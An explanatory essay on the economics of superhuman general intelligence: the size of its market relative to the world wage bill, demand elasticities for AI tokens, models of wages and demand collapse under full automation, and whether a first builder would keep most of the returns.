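# Who Would Buy Superhuman General Intelligence, and Would Its First Builder Keep the Returns?

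## What would be sold, and what are the two questions?

Superhuman general intelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that does every economically useful task better than people can. Nobody has built it. Unlike anything now on sale, it could replace the work that most of its possible buyers live on. Economists therefore ask who would buy it once most people no longer get their income from wages. They also ask whether the first company or country to build it would keep most of the money the system made.

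A related and looser term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares two companies' definitions. In 2018 OpenAI described autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", whereas Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft describes a point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks. The difference matters for wages because people can still charge for work that only they can do, and none would remain if machines did everything. The stricter definition is therefore more useful for questions about wages. Under that definition, AGI at least matches people at every economically useful task, and superhuman general intelligence beats them at every one.

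*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that economic definitions of this kind mix a claim about capability with the economics of deployment. A machine can displace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's mind. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo separates the two by defining AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power ("compute") into every type of useful work. Compute itself is a separate and limited resource. So AGI makes it possible to automate a job, but whether anyone does so depends on the price of compute. If an hour of machine therapy used $500 of compute and a human therapist charged $100, the therapist would keep the job.

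### Work on a meter

The customer buys work, and the seller bills for it by quantity. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has described a future where people buy intelligence "on a meter" as they buy electricity or water, according to a reposted press article, *Sam Altman says OpenAI wants to sell intelligence like a utility*. AI companies already charge this way, by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and customers can pay double for faster output.

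Tokens convert roughly into hours of human work. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025), the research institute Epoch AI gives the example of debugging a program, which takes a software engineer an hour and costs the employer $50 to $100. OpenAI's GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a task of that length, which cost $1 to $10 at $10 per million tokens. The same number of tokens from Fable 5.2 would cost $4 to $40, which is still less than the engineer's pay. But Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are already not worth Fable 5.2's price.

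The supply of this work depends on chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's models produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. An eight-hour day of work like debugging uses 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so that output would cover the daily work of 2.4 to 24 million people, on tasks the models could do. Averaging this with a second method, based on the speed of human thought, gave 7 million "digital workers", but the range (400,000 to around 300 million) is so wide that only the order of magnitude is of much use. The rate of growth is more certain. The industry can double its chips in a year, much faster than a country can increase its population. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measured an even faster rise in the capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips produced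 over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

Unlike human labour, the product can be copied. A firm that wants a second brilliant engineer has to find one and pay her what she could earn elsewhere, but a firm with a brilliant model can start another copy on any free chip. *Counting AGIs* opens with a passage by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that the machines used to train a model can afterwards run millions of instances of it. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

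The strongest systems on public sale in late 2026 are Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz credits Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in theoretical physics. Neither system is AGI in the strict sense. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. The best models of a month earlier had averaged 65 percent on such tasks in Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026).

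### Some economic terms

Final demand is spending on goods that people want for their own sake, such as a family's bread, and on investment, such as the baker's new oven. The baker's spending on flour is intermediate demand, because making bread uses up the flour. Much of the AI now on sale is an intermediate good, like the flour. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "a new standard for professional work", and a law firm that rents such a model to draft contracts will keep paying only as long as somebody wants contracts.

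The labour share is the fraction of national income that employers pay as wages and salaries. The rest goes to the owners of capital, land and other assets. If a café has $100 left after paying its suppliers and pays $60 of that to its staff, its labour share is 60 percent. The labour share for American businesses outside farming was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the preceding year, real hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent and output per hour by 2.1 percent, so the labour share can fall even while pay rises.

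People also differ in the share of extra income they spend on consumption, which is called the marginal propensity to consume. A cleaner who gets a $100 bonus may spend $90 of it within the month, a propensity of 0.9, while a millionaire who gets the same amount may spend $10.

A seller's fixed cost is what it pays however much it sells, and its marginal cost is what one more unit adds. Shooting a film costs millions, but letting one more person into a half-empty cinema costs almost nothing. Training a model is a fixed cost, like shooting the film. Running it for another hour is a marginal cost, like admitting another viewer, but it is not close to zero because the hour uses scarce chips and electricity. Training and running models use some of the same hardware. Anthropic's bill for computing and related buildings and equipment came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared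 with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Market power is a seller's ability to hold its price above cost without losing its customers to rivals. The only petrol station on a desert road has it. Market power largely determines value capture, the part of the value a product creates that its seller keeps as profit. If an engineer would charge $75 for the debugging job and a model can do it with $3 of chip time, the model creates $72 of value. With several rival models, the price might fall to $5, which leaves the seller $2 and the customer $70. A seller without rivals might charge $60 and keep $57. That $57 goes to the seller's owners, who could be a founder, a million pension savers or a government.

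### The circular flow of income

One person's spending is another person's income, and economists draw this as a loop between households and firms. An economy without government or foreign trade might produce goods worth 100 in a year. Firms pay 60 in wages, and the other 40 goes to the owners of firms, machines and land. The workers spend all their wages on consumption. The owners consume 20 and invest 20 in new machines. Total spending is 60 + 20 + 20 = 100, which is exactly enough to buy what the firms made, so the loop can repeat next year.

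If AI now does all the work, wages fall to zero. The economy can still make at least 100 of goods, because machines have replaced the workers' effort. If firms can sell all of it, total income is still at least 100, but it all goes to owners, including the owners of the AI company, which charges firms a fee for the work they used to pay staff to do.

| Flow | With wages of 60 | With no wages, if everything sells |
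|---|---|---|
| Wages to workers | 60 | 0 |
| Income to owners | 40 | 100 |
| Spending by workers | 60 | 0 |
| Consumption and investment by owners | 40 | 100 |

The difficulty is in the last line, because the owners don't have to raise their spending from 40 to 100. They could do so by consuming more or by building more machines and data centres. They could also give part of their income to the former workers, through taxes or by choice, and the former workers would spend it. If they do none of these things, goods go unsold and firms cut production. The argument that automation leads to a collapse in demand starts from this case.

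Zero wages are an extreme case, and wages never fall that far in Restrepo's model. A person who does a job frees some compute for other uses, so employers will pay up to the value of the compute saved. That value stays bounded while compute and output keep growing. Suppose output in the small economy rises from 100 to 1,000 and the wage bill stays at 60. The labour share drops from 60 to 6 percent, although nobody has taken a pay cut. The workers can buy as much as before, but someone else now has to buy or invest the other 940. Restrepo models where the income goes, but by assuming a competitive economy that uses all its resources, he also assumes that the goods are sold.

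### Two claims

Both questions are easier to handle as claims that can be true or false. The claim about demand is that *there will be too few customers*. It is true if, once machines do the work, people and institutions with money persistently want to consume and invest less than the economy can produce. It is false if owners, governments or people living on transfers replace wage earners' lost spending. A bad year or two during the changeover would not show that the claim is true.

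The other claim is that *whoever builds it first keeps most of the returns*. "Returns" means profit, which can be a small part of the value created. If the technology creates $1,000 of value, and all sellers together earn $50 in profit, of which the leader earns $40, the leader has 80 percent of the returns but 4 percent of the value. The claim requires that the leader still earn most of the profit after others have built systems nearly as good, an outcome known as winner-take-most. A first-mover advantage, which is a lead that runs out with time, would not be enough.

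The idea that the first builder might take everything began as an idea about power rather than profits. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead that nobody could oppose it. He called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, and defined it as superiority, in technology and other respects, great enough to give its holder "complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also require more than the power to destroy, since the winner may have to be safe from attack.

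An online reading group on the book, which KatjaGrace (2014) hosted in *Superintelligence 7*, debated how big such a lead would have to be. They discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a ten-thousandfold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One member thought this far too strict, because controlling the world's main armies would be enough and would not take half of world output. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that ten-thousandfold was if anything modest. It would turn a billion dollars' worth of work into ten trillion, still only a fraction of what the world produces, and a thousandfold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He did see one realistic route, a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research became what everyone needed, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources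 might end up with 90 percent. He thought this not too likely, and without such a jump he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Christiano's calculations are about shares of the world economy, which turned a theory of conquest into a claim about markets. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) has since given the economic version its own name, for a lead that widens through its own feedback. The two versions still differ because the leader needs customers to profit from sales but not to dominate the world.

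For that reason the two claims are in tension. Suppose that in the small economy a single AI company replaces all the workers and charges the firms the 60 they used to pay in wages. The firms can pay only out of their sales, and the people who bought 60 of their goods have just lost their income. If nobody replaces that spending, sales fall to 40 and the firms cannot pay the 60. A sole seller does badly when it has too few customers, and its own success could cause that shortage. The more of the returns one company keeps, the more of the economy's spending depends on its owners, and if they are few and rich, they would probably consume little of each extra dollar.

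The leader's one way around this is to stop selling the intelligence and use it directly. It could run its own factories and laboratories, trade on financial markets while there are still others to trade with, or design weapons for a government. Its return would then increasingly be goods and control over resources, which is much closer to what Bostrom had in mind than to a software business.

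## How large is the market for intelligence that can do any job?

Superhuman general intelligence would be a replacement for labour, so the usual estimate of its market is what the world now pays for labour. World output was $118.2 trillion in 2025, and the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects $126.3 trillion for 2026. Labour received 52.6 percent of output in 2025, down from 53.0 percent ten years earlier, according to the UN's *Reduced inequalities*. Multiplying output by that share gives a world wage bill of about $62 trillion for 2025 and, if the share holds, $66 trillion for 2026.

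"Wage bill" is a slightly loose name for this sum. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that the share also includes employers' social contributions and the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their work, such as the labour of a farmer who hires nobody. The total also depends on the exchange rate. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poor countries, the IMF projects world GDP of $222.8 trillion for 2026, and labour's part is about $117 trillion. The lower figure, at market exchange rates, is the better guide here because a firm in a poor country would have to buy computing at world prices.

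AI companies have used numbers of this kind to attract investors. Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI, says its potential market is all wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Anthropic's figure was $30 trillion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026). The investor Alex Brunicki told the magazine that such a figure equates the market for AI with the labour market for any work the AI can do. He doubted that Anthropic could capture a large share of it if companies turned to industry-specific models built on cheaper open systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* more sceptically compared the claim with Uber's earlier practice of counting every car journey as part of its market.

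### Why the wage bill is not revenue

The wage bill measures what the work is worth to employers now. An AI seller would receive that much only if it could charge as much as the workers did.

Suppose AI does work for which employers now pay $50 trillion, about three quarters of the world total, at 5 percent of the cost. If competition forces AI sellers to pass on the whole saving, they take in $2.5 trillion. The other $47.5 trillion stays with the employers, or goes to their customers if the employers also have to compete on price. If the sellers then spend $2 trillion on chips and electricity, they keep $0.5 trillion, or 1 percent of what the work used to cost.

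A seller without rivals could charge more, but the example would still assume that customers buy only as much work at the new price as they did at the old one. At a twentieth of the price, they would surely buy more. A landlord who has never paid a lawyer to read a contract might have every contract read, and a school might give each pupil a tutor. The wage bill leaves out work that nobody does today because it costs too much.

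### How much more would people buy?

Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1 percent fall in price. If the elasticity stays the same over a large price change, the new quantity is the old quantity times (new price ÷ old price)^(−elasticity). Revenue is price times quantity, so it is multiplied by (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity).

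After a 90 percent price cut, revenue falls to about 0.3 times its original level if the elasticity is 0.5, and rises to about 3.2 times if it is 1.5. The last column of the table applies the same formula to the $50 trillion of work, with the price cut to 5 percent of its original level.

| Elasticity | Quantity after a 90% price cut | Revenue after a 90% price cut | Revenue from the $50 trillion of work at 5% of its old price |
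|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.1 times | $2.5 trillion |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | $11 trillion |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | $50 trillion |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | $224 trillion |

So the estimate of $2.5 trillion depends on an elasticity of zero, and even a modest response to lower prices makes the market several times larger. The $224 trillion in the bottom row is more than the world now produces, so customers could spend that much only if output had grown enormously. Elasticities also differ between kinds of work. A firm needs one payslip per employee each month however cheap payslips become, but it may want almost unlimited software.

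The best measurement so far comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They collected prices and usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of AI models. Expensive models are usually better and sell well in spite of their price, so comparing them with cheaper models would give a misleading picture of how price affects usage. The economists therefore used open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so that several companies can host the same model at different prices. They compared hosts of the same model on the same day, using 32,539 daily observations, and adjusted for differences in speed, delay and the length of text that each host accepts.

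The estimated elasticity was 0.55 without controlling for model quality and 1.08 with the model held fixed. The preferred estimate, which also removes lasting differences between hosts, was 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. At 1.11, a 90 percent price cut would raise revenue by 29 percent. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the same cut could halve revenue or more than triple it.

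The figure for the whole market is probably lower than 1.11. When one host cuts its price, part of its new business comes from other hosts, which adds nothing to total demand. Some of the switching wasn't the customer's decision, because OpenRouter's software can send requests to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues conclude that in the short run cheaper AI does not raise total spending on it. They leave open whether it does in the longer run, when firms have time to reorganise around the technology, and the use of AI has grown hugely as its price has fallen. Their estimate is also a poor guide to whether employers would replace workers with AI, because choosing between two hosts of one model is very different from choosing between a model and an accountant.

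### Restrepo's model of work and computing

Elasticities describe how buyers respond while the rest of the economy stays much as it is. Restrepo tries to model the economy after machines can do everything. In the model, the amount of each kind of work that gets done is the human labour put into it plus the human labour its compute can replace. The second term is the compute used divided by the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour.

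Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, meaning that either the quantity or the value of this work must grow without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people, moving goods, science and national defence. Supplementary work can stay limited in both quantity and value while output grows without limit. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

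In the model, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose people delivered all the goods and machines did everything else. Factories would make more every year as compute grew, while the number of drivers stayed the same. The price of delivery would climb until it was worth using compute for delivery too. People might still drive, but alongside machines. Only supplementary work can remain entirely human, because a shortage of it never becomes expensive enough to justify using compute to do it.

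Total output then takes a simple form. If all work is bottleneck work,

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Y is output, Q is the stock of compute, H is all human labour expressed as the compute needed to replace it, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. Before AGI, people and computers multiply each other's effect, as when a faster computer makes an engineer more productive. Afterwards their contributions simply add up. Output becomes linear in compute, and more compute no longer makes a worker more valuable.

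For example, suppose an economy has 100 million workers, one unit of compute could replace each of them, and each unit produces $50,000 of output a year. With 100 million units of compute, output is $10 trillion, and workers and owners of compute each get half. If compute grows to 10 billion units, output rises to $505 trillion. Each worker still earns $50,000, the cost of the compute that could replace them, but the workers' share of output falls to 1 percent. People in supplementary jobs that are not automated earn less than that cost, since otherwise firms would save money by automating them.

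How soon this happens depends on how much compute a job takes. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and, from a 2023 count, 10^21 for all the economy's computers. By those numbers, the computers together matched only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Epoch AI's rough count of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI alone suggests that many tasks need far less compute than a brain uses, or that the 2023 count is badly out of date. Restrepo's long-run figure for the economy's compute is 10^54, which would make the human contribution negligible on any estimate of the brain's compute.

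The market for machine work can grow larger than the total wage bill, since the value of that work in the example grows to a hundred times all wages. But the income goes to whoever owns the compute. The economic model treats AGI as a recipe that anyone with chips can use for free, so a company that only designed AI models would earn nothing unless it had market power, which the economic model rules out by assuming perfect competition.

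Restrepo's account of the transition also helps explain when the wage bill is a fair estimate of revenue. Take a surgeon who earns $400,000. If compute is scarce, a hospital replaces her only once the compute for her work costs no more than she does, so the owners of compute receive roughly what she earned. If compute is plentiful but the algorithm is missing, her pay is high because nobody else can do the work. When the algorithm arrives and the compute costs $40,000, her wage drops to $40,000 at once. The other $360,000, which was a scarcity premium, goes to the hospital or its patients instead of to an AI seller. The debugging job priced earlier, which Fable 5.2 does for less than an engineer's pay, is closer to the second case.

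### Could wages fall below subsistence?

In the example above wages stayed at $50,000, but that depended on compute and labour being the only scarce resources. Matthew Barnett, in an essay for Epoch AI, argues that other scarce resources could push wages below what a person needs to stay alive. He starts from a standard formula in which output depends on technology, labour, capital and land:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1.

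Here A is the level of technology, which differs from Restrepo's A. L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, and W is land. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. If AGI can replace any worker, running more copies of it is like adding workers, and each one adds less output than the last.

How far wages fall depends on what else grows along with the machines. Let a be 0.6, b 0.3 and c 0.1, and suppose AGI multiplies the labour supply by a thousand. If nothing else changes, the wage falls to 6 percent of its old level. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls only by half, and doubling technology would restore it. Barnett accepts that this might happen, since AGI would speed up both construction and invention, and he thinks wages could rise for many years. But he worries that in the near future chips will multiply quickly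 while railways and factories will not.

He argues that in the long run, land and energy are limited and invention must slow down. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once productivity stops growing, adding more machines lowers wages even if capital keeps pace. If all workers were human, wages would stop falling at subsistence, because people who cannot eat cannot work. Machines can work for less than that, as long as their wages cover their energy, and their demand for land would also raise the price of farmland.

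The principle of comparative advantage, often cited as a reason for optimism, does not prevent wages from falling below subsistence. It implies that people and machines can both gain from trade even if the machines are better at everything, but, as Barnett points out, it sets no minimum on what the people earn. He guesses that the chance of wages falling this low is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Even then, people could live well on dividends, state benefits or charity.

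Restrepo has the strongest reply. If 1 percent of workers moved to a town that used no AI, organised production as it was before AGI, and needed only labour, they would produce 1 percent of the old economy's output and earn their old wages. If pay outside the town were lower than that, moving there would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges its resources to produce as much as possible, so the move cannot raise output. Total wages therefore cannot fall below their level before AGI, although workers in a particular trade can still lose.

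The reply fails where Barnett's argument is strongest, because the town needs fields and power, and a data centre might outbid it for both. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if other resources are scarce, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even with scarcity, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise, so people as a group would not be poorer, but this is little help to someone who owns no land. The disagreement is mostly about who owns the scarce resources and how long invention can make up for the scarcity. Barnett's argument is convincing for the distant future, but his limits on invention give little support to the one-in-three chance within 20 years. That estimate has to rest on a shortage of factories and other physical capital, which AGI might itself relieve.

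Employers won't pay more for a machine than a person would charge for the same work, so lower wages would also mean lower prices for anyone selling intelligence. The market's value, as measured by the wage bill, would fall too.

### Do buyers want a general worker?

All these estimates treat labour as one large market. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that customers want particular services, such as a translation, a diagnosis or a design for a bridge. A system can provide any of these within a set time and budget without being an agent that pursues its own goals across every field. AI can also develop new services, so a large enough collection of services could cover every task, including new ones, without any single system being a general agent. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". If he is right, there would be thousands of markets,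 each with its own prices and competitors.

Purchases on OpenRouter fit this description fairly well. Demirer and colleagues found that programming accounted for nearly half of recent usage, and role-play and technology for roughly 15 percent each. No model led in every category. Customers also chose different levels of intelligence for different jobs, and most usage went to models well below the best available. On a benchmark index where the best models scored above 0.7, the models used for programming averaged 0.51 and those used for translation averaged 0.32.

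Prices also varied, in ways that would be hard to predict from wages. Users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) and $0.16 for legal work, slightly less than for translation. Lawyers are expensive, but these customers evidently found cheap models good enough for their legal tasks. Multiplying lawyers' salaries by the share of legal work that AI can do would have given a poor forecast of this revenue. However, OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software companies, and a large law firm might choose differently.

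The supply side fits Drexler's picture less well, because the same general models serve very different markets. Google's models led in just over half of the twelve categories. In a typical month, more than half of firms using Microsoft's Azure cloud service used only one model, and most of the rest gave one model over 90 percent of their usage. Training is a fixed cost, so a developer that has paid for a general model can offer it for both translation and tax advice without training a separate model for each. One exception is Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap model that xAI built for programming, which took the lead in that category from Anthropic's general models. Brunicki also expects specialized models, built for particular industries.

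Drexler therefore seems to have been right about what customers want. If his argument means that separate systems would supply it, he has so far been wrong, because customers rent a general model and give it a particular job. His distinction between a general model and a general agent still holds, since a model that can do any task need not have aims beyond that task. But a customer who wants to replace an employee may want something closer to an agent, because much of an employee's value lies in noticing work that nobody has specified, which is hard to order as a separate service.

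### What customers spend now

American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026). Across all private employees outside farming, the 2026 figure comes to roughly $280 billion, or about 1.6 percent of Mechanize's figure of $18 trillion for American wages.

In an interview, excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar gave a narrower and lower estimate of $110 billion for spending on generative AI outside China in the year to June 2026. This counts what customers paid, including ordinary businesses buying from OpenAI or Anthropic, whereas the Atlanta Fed's figure covers all the AI investment that firms planned. Azhar's total is less than 0.2 percent of the world wage bill, and the $2.5 trillion in the earlier example is about 23 times Azhar's total. If American firms kept raising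 their AI spending by half each year, as they planned to in 2026, they alone would reach $2.5 trillion in five to six years. They would keep doing so only if the AI earned them more than it cost.

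## Who buys the output when wages disappear?

The fear that automation will leave firms without customers is much older than AI, and economists call arguments of this kind underconsumption.

The most famous version of this question is an anecdote in which Henry Ford II shows Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, round a newly automated factory. Ford asks how Reuther will get the robots to pay union dues, and Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars. Lighter (2014), in *Quote in the News*, reports the findings of the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole. Reuther did claim to have had such a conversation in the early 1950s, but with "a company official" he didn't identify as Ford. The earliest evidence O'Toole found comes from a union conference on automation in November 1954. So the exchange probably never took place between these two men, and the only evidence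 for the original conversation is Reuther's own account.

Reuther had made the same argument in earnest in 1946, when he led a 113-day strike at General Motors for a 30 percent raise with no increase in car prices. According to WardsAuto's *Solidarity...for a while*, he told the company that without a more realistic distribution of wealth, "we won't get enough to keep this machine going". Employers answered that machines create customers by making goods cheap. Time's *Automation* quotes Benjamin Fairless of U.S. Steel, who estimated that a 1955 car built with the tools of 1908 would have cost more than $65,000, and hardly anyone would have bought one. He was right about cars, but his customers had wages, and people with no income can't buy even a cheap car.

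Two technology writers later applied the argument to an economy where machines do most of the work. Martin Ford wrote in *The Lights in the Tunnel* that after enough automation "an economy driven by mass-market production must ultimately go into decline", because workers and customers are the same people. Jaron Lanier argued in *Who Owns the Future* that the economy would shrink if most people couldn't buy what technology can produce. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas traces his interest in the problem to these books.

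In a transcript that Brookings (2015) published, a speaker used the same question as reassurance, arguing that robots cannot take all our jobs because robots don't eat, so nobody would be left to buy the burgers they make. But each burger chain may still replace its own cooks, even if all the chains end up worse off when they all do so. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this problem.

### A memo from June 2028

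The argument reached Wall Street in February 2026 through *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo dated 30 June 2028. The investment research firm Citrini Research wrote it with the entrepreneur Alap Shah. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

In Citrini's scenario, AI improves, and companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose sales. Those companies cut more jobs to protect their profits and use the savings to buy still more AI, which repeats the cycle. In an ordinary recession, companies stop building when demand falls, and the excess that caused the slump eventually disappears. Citrini argues that falling demand would not slow purchases of AI, because companies would pay for it out of their payrolls. An imaginary firm that used to spend $100 million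 a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

By June 2028 in the scenario, unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. Labour's share of GDP has fallen to 46 percent, from 56 percent in 2024. The recession began in early 2027 and was severe because the people losing their jobs were well paid. In Citrini's figures, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, so a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. Many of those who lose their jobs have mortgages. A product manager who earned $180,000 now earns $45,000 driving for Uber, and lenders in the $13 trillion mortgage market begin to doubt loans they had thought safe.

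The essay came out on a Sunday. The next day the S&P 500 fell 1.04 percent and the Dow Jones index 1.66 percent, according to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026). American Express, whose ruin the essay describes, lost 7.2 percent, and The Edge Singapore reported falls of at least 6 percent for DoorDash, KKR and Blackstone, which the essay also mentions. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. There were other causes too. President Trump had threatened higher tariffs, and tension with Iran was rising. The largest fall that day, IBM's 13 percent, followed Anthropic's announcement that its coding tool could modernise the old programs that run on IBM machines, according to Brady's *The viral ‘Ghost GDP’ essay predicting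 a devastating AI doom loop* (2026).

The essay's most quoted phrase is "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". This cannot be literally true. Statisticians can measure GDP by what an economy produces or by what its members spend, and the two totals have to match. Two days after the essay appeared, the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) objected that if measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. In Citrini's story, investment rises because companies put their record profits into computing. The imaginary firm cut $30 million from its payroll. Half of that went to AI suppliers and the other half to its owners or customers, and the effect on total spending depends on what the recipients did with the money.

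Citadel's objection refutes the phrase but doesn't rule out the recession. In the scenario, real GDP and spending fall together from early 2027, which is consistent with accounting rules. Aberdeen Investments' *Global Macro Research* took a similar view and added a scenario called "AI eats all the jobs" to its forecasts. The scenario was inspired by Citrini's, but Aberdeen considered its own economics more coherent.

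It is too early to check most of the memo against events. In *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, Pringle (2026) described the American economy in November as booming, although the economists she reported on saw a growing risk of recession. That fits the memo and its critics' views equally well, because the memo's recession doesn't begin until 2027.

### A model of a demand collapse

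Citrini tells a story without writing down a model, so it is hard to see which assumptions its conclusions depend on. Imas did write down a model, which starts with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. The owners are rich, but each is full after 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When someone invents nets that fish by themselves, the fishermen switch to picking coconuts, and everybody can be better off. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts, and the workers have no other work and earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the only customers are the 10 owners, who want 20 units each, so output is 200.

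Most forecasts of growth from AI leave this possibility out because they assume that the economy produces whatever it can. In Imas's model, firms instead produce only what people want to buy and leave the machines they don't need idle.

People's spending has two parts. One is baseline consumption, which doesn't depend on current income. The other depends on income through the marginal propensity to consume, which is 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners. For the economy as a whole the propensity is an average of the two, weighted by the share of income each group receives:

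m = 0.9 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s),

where s is the labour share. Total spending is baseline consumption B plus m times output, and in this version of the model nobody invests, so output Y must equal that spending. Solving Y = B + mY gives

Y = B ÷ (1 − m).

Advanced AI raises baseline consumption, B, by making goods cheaper, but only up to a ceiling, because people want only so much of each good. It lowers m by moving income from workers to owners. In Imas's example, prices fall by 30 percent and the labour share drops from 60 to 5 percent.

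| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share, s | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Fraction of income spent, m | 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62 | 0.045 + 0.19 = 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption, B | 38 | 40 |
| Output, B ÷ (1 − m) | 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100 | 40 ÷ 0.765 ≈ 52 |

Output almost halves, although the economy could produce far more than before. Cheaper goods on their own would have raised it to about 105, but it falls because less of each extra dollar of income gets spent again. Before, each extra dollar led to 62 cents of new spending, which became someone else's income and was partly spent in turn, so a dollar of baseline consumption supported $2.63 of output. Afterwards, only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar gets spent again, and a dollar of baseline consumption supports $1.31 of output.

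After the collapse, baseline consumption makes up 40 of the 52 units sold, but workers earn less than 3 in total, so their wages can pay for little of it. Owners receive about 50 and spend only 10 of it beyond their own baseline consumption. Output can therefore stay even as high as 52 only if owners' unspent income pays for the rest of baseline consumption, perhaps because they lend it to former workers or buy their houses. Once the former workers had nothing left to sell or borrow against, output would fall further.

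### How far must the labour share fall?

Imas also calculates the labour share below which output ends up lower than it started. With his numbers, this threshold is (0.8 − 0.38g) ÷ 0.7, where g is the ratio of new to old baseline consumption.

| Rise in baseline consumption | Output falls if the labour share drops below |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 5% (the example above) | 57% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 33% |
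| 100% | 6% |
| More than about 110% | Output rises whatever happens to the labour share |

Imas concludes that the labour share would have to fall a lot before output shrank, but that follows only if cheap goods lead to plenty of new spending. In his own example, a fall from 60 to just under 57 percent would be enough to shrink output, and Citrini's 46 percent would also shrink it unless baseline consumption grew by a quarter.

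A model this fragile is hard to reconcile with history. By Citrini's figures, labour's share of American GDP fell from 64 percent in 1974 to 56 percent in 2024, yet output grew several times over. Other spending evidently made up for the lost wages. Investment is one of the main candidates, and the simpler version of the model omits it.

### What investment adds

In a well-functioning economy, the owners' savings would be invested. If they saved more, interest rates would fall and firms would borrow the money to build things. Imas therefore includes investment, but also a lower limit on interest rates. Savers who can hold cash at zero interest won't lend at rates much below zero. If firms would invest all the savings only at a rate of minus 5 percent, the rate can't fall far enough. Economists call this a liquidity trap or, if it lasts for years, secular stagnation.

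The economy now starts with output of 100, made up of 15 of investment, 62 of consumption that depends on income, and 23 of baseline consumption. After the labour share collapses to 5 percent, people would spend only about 47 at that level of output, so investment would have to supply more than half of spending to keep output at 100. Imas thinks this is unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. If firms keep investing 15 percent of output, output settles at 23 ÷ (1 − 0.235 − 0.15), or about 37. The slump is deeper than in the model without investment because weak sales discourage investment and the stock of machines shrinks.

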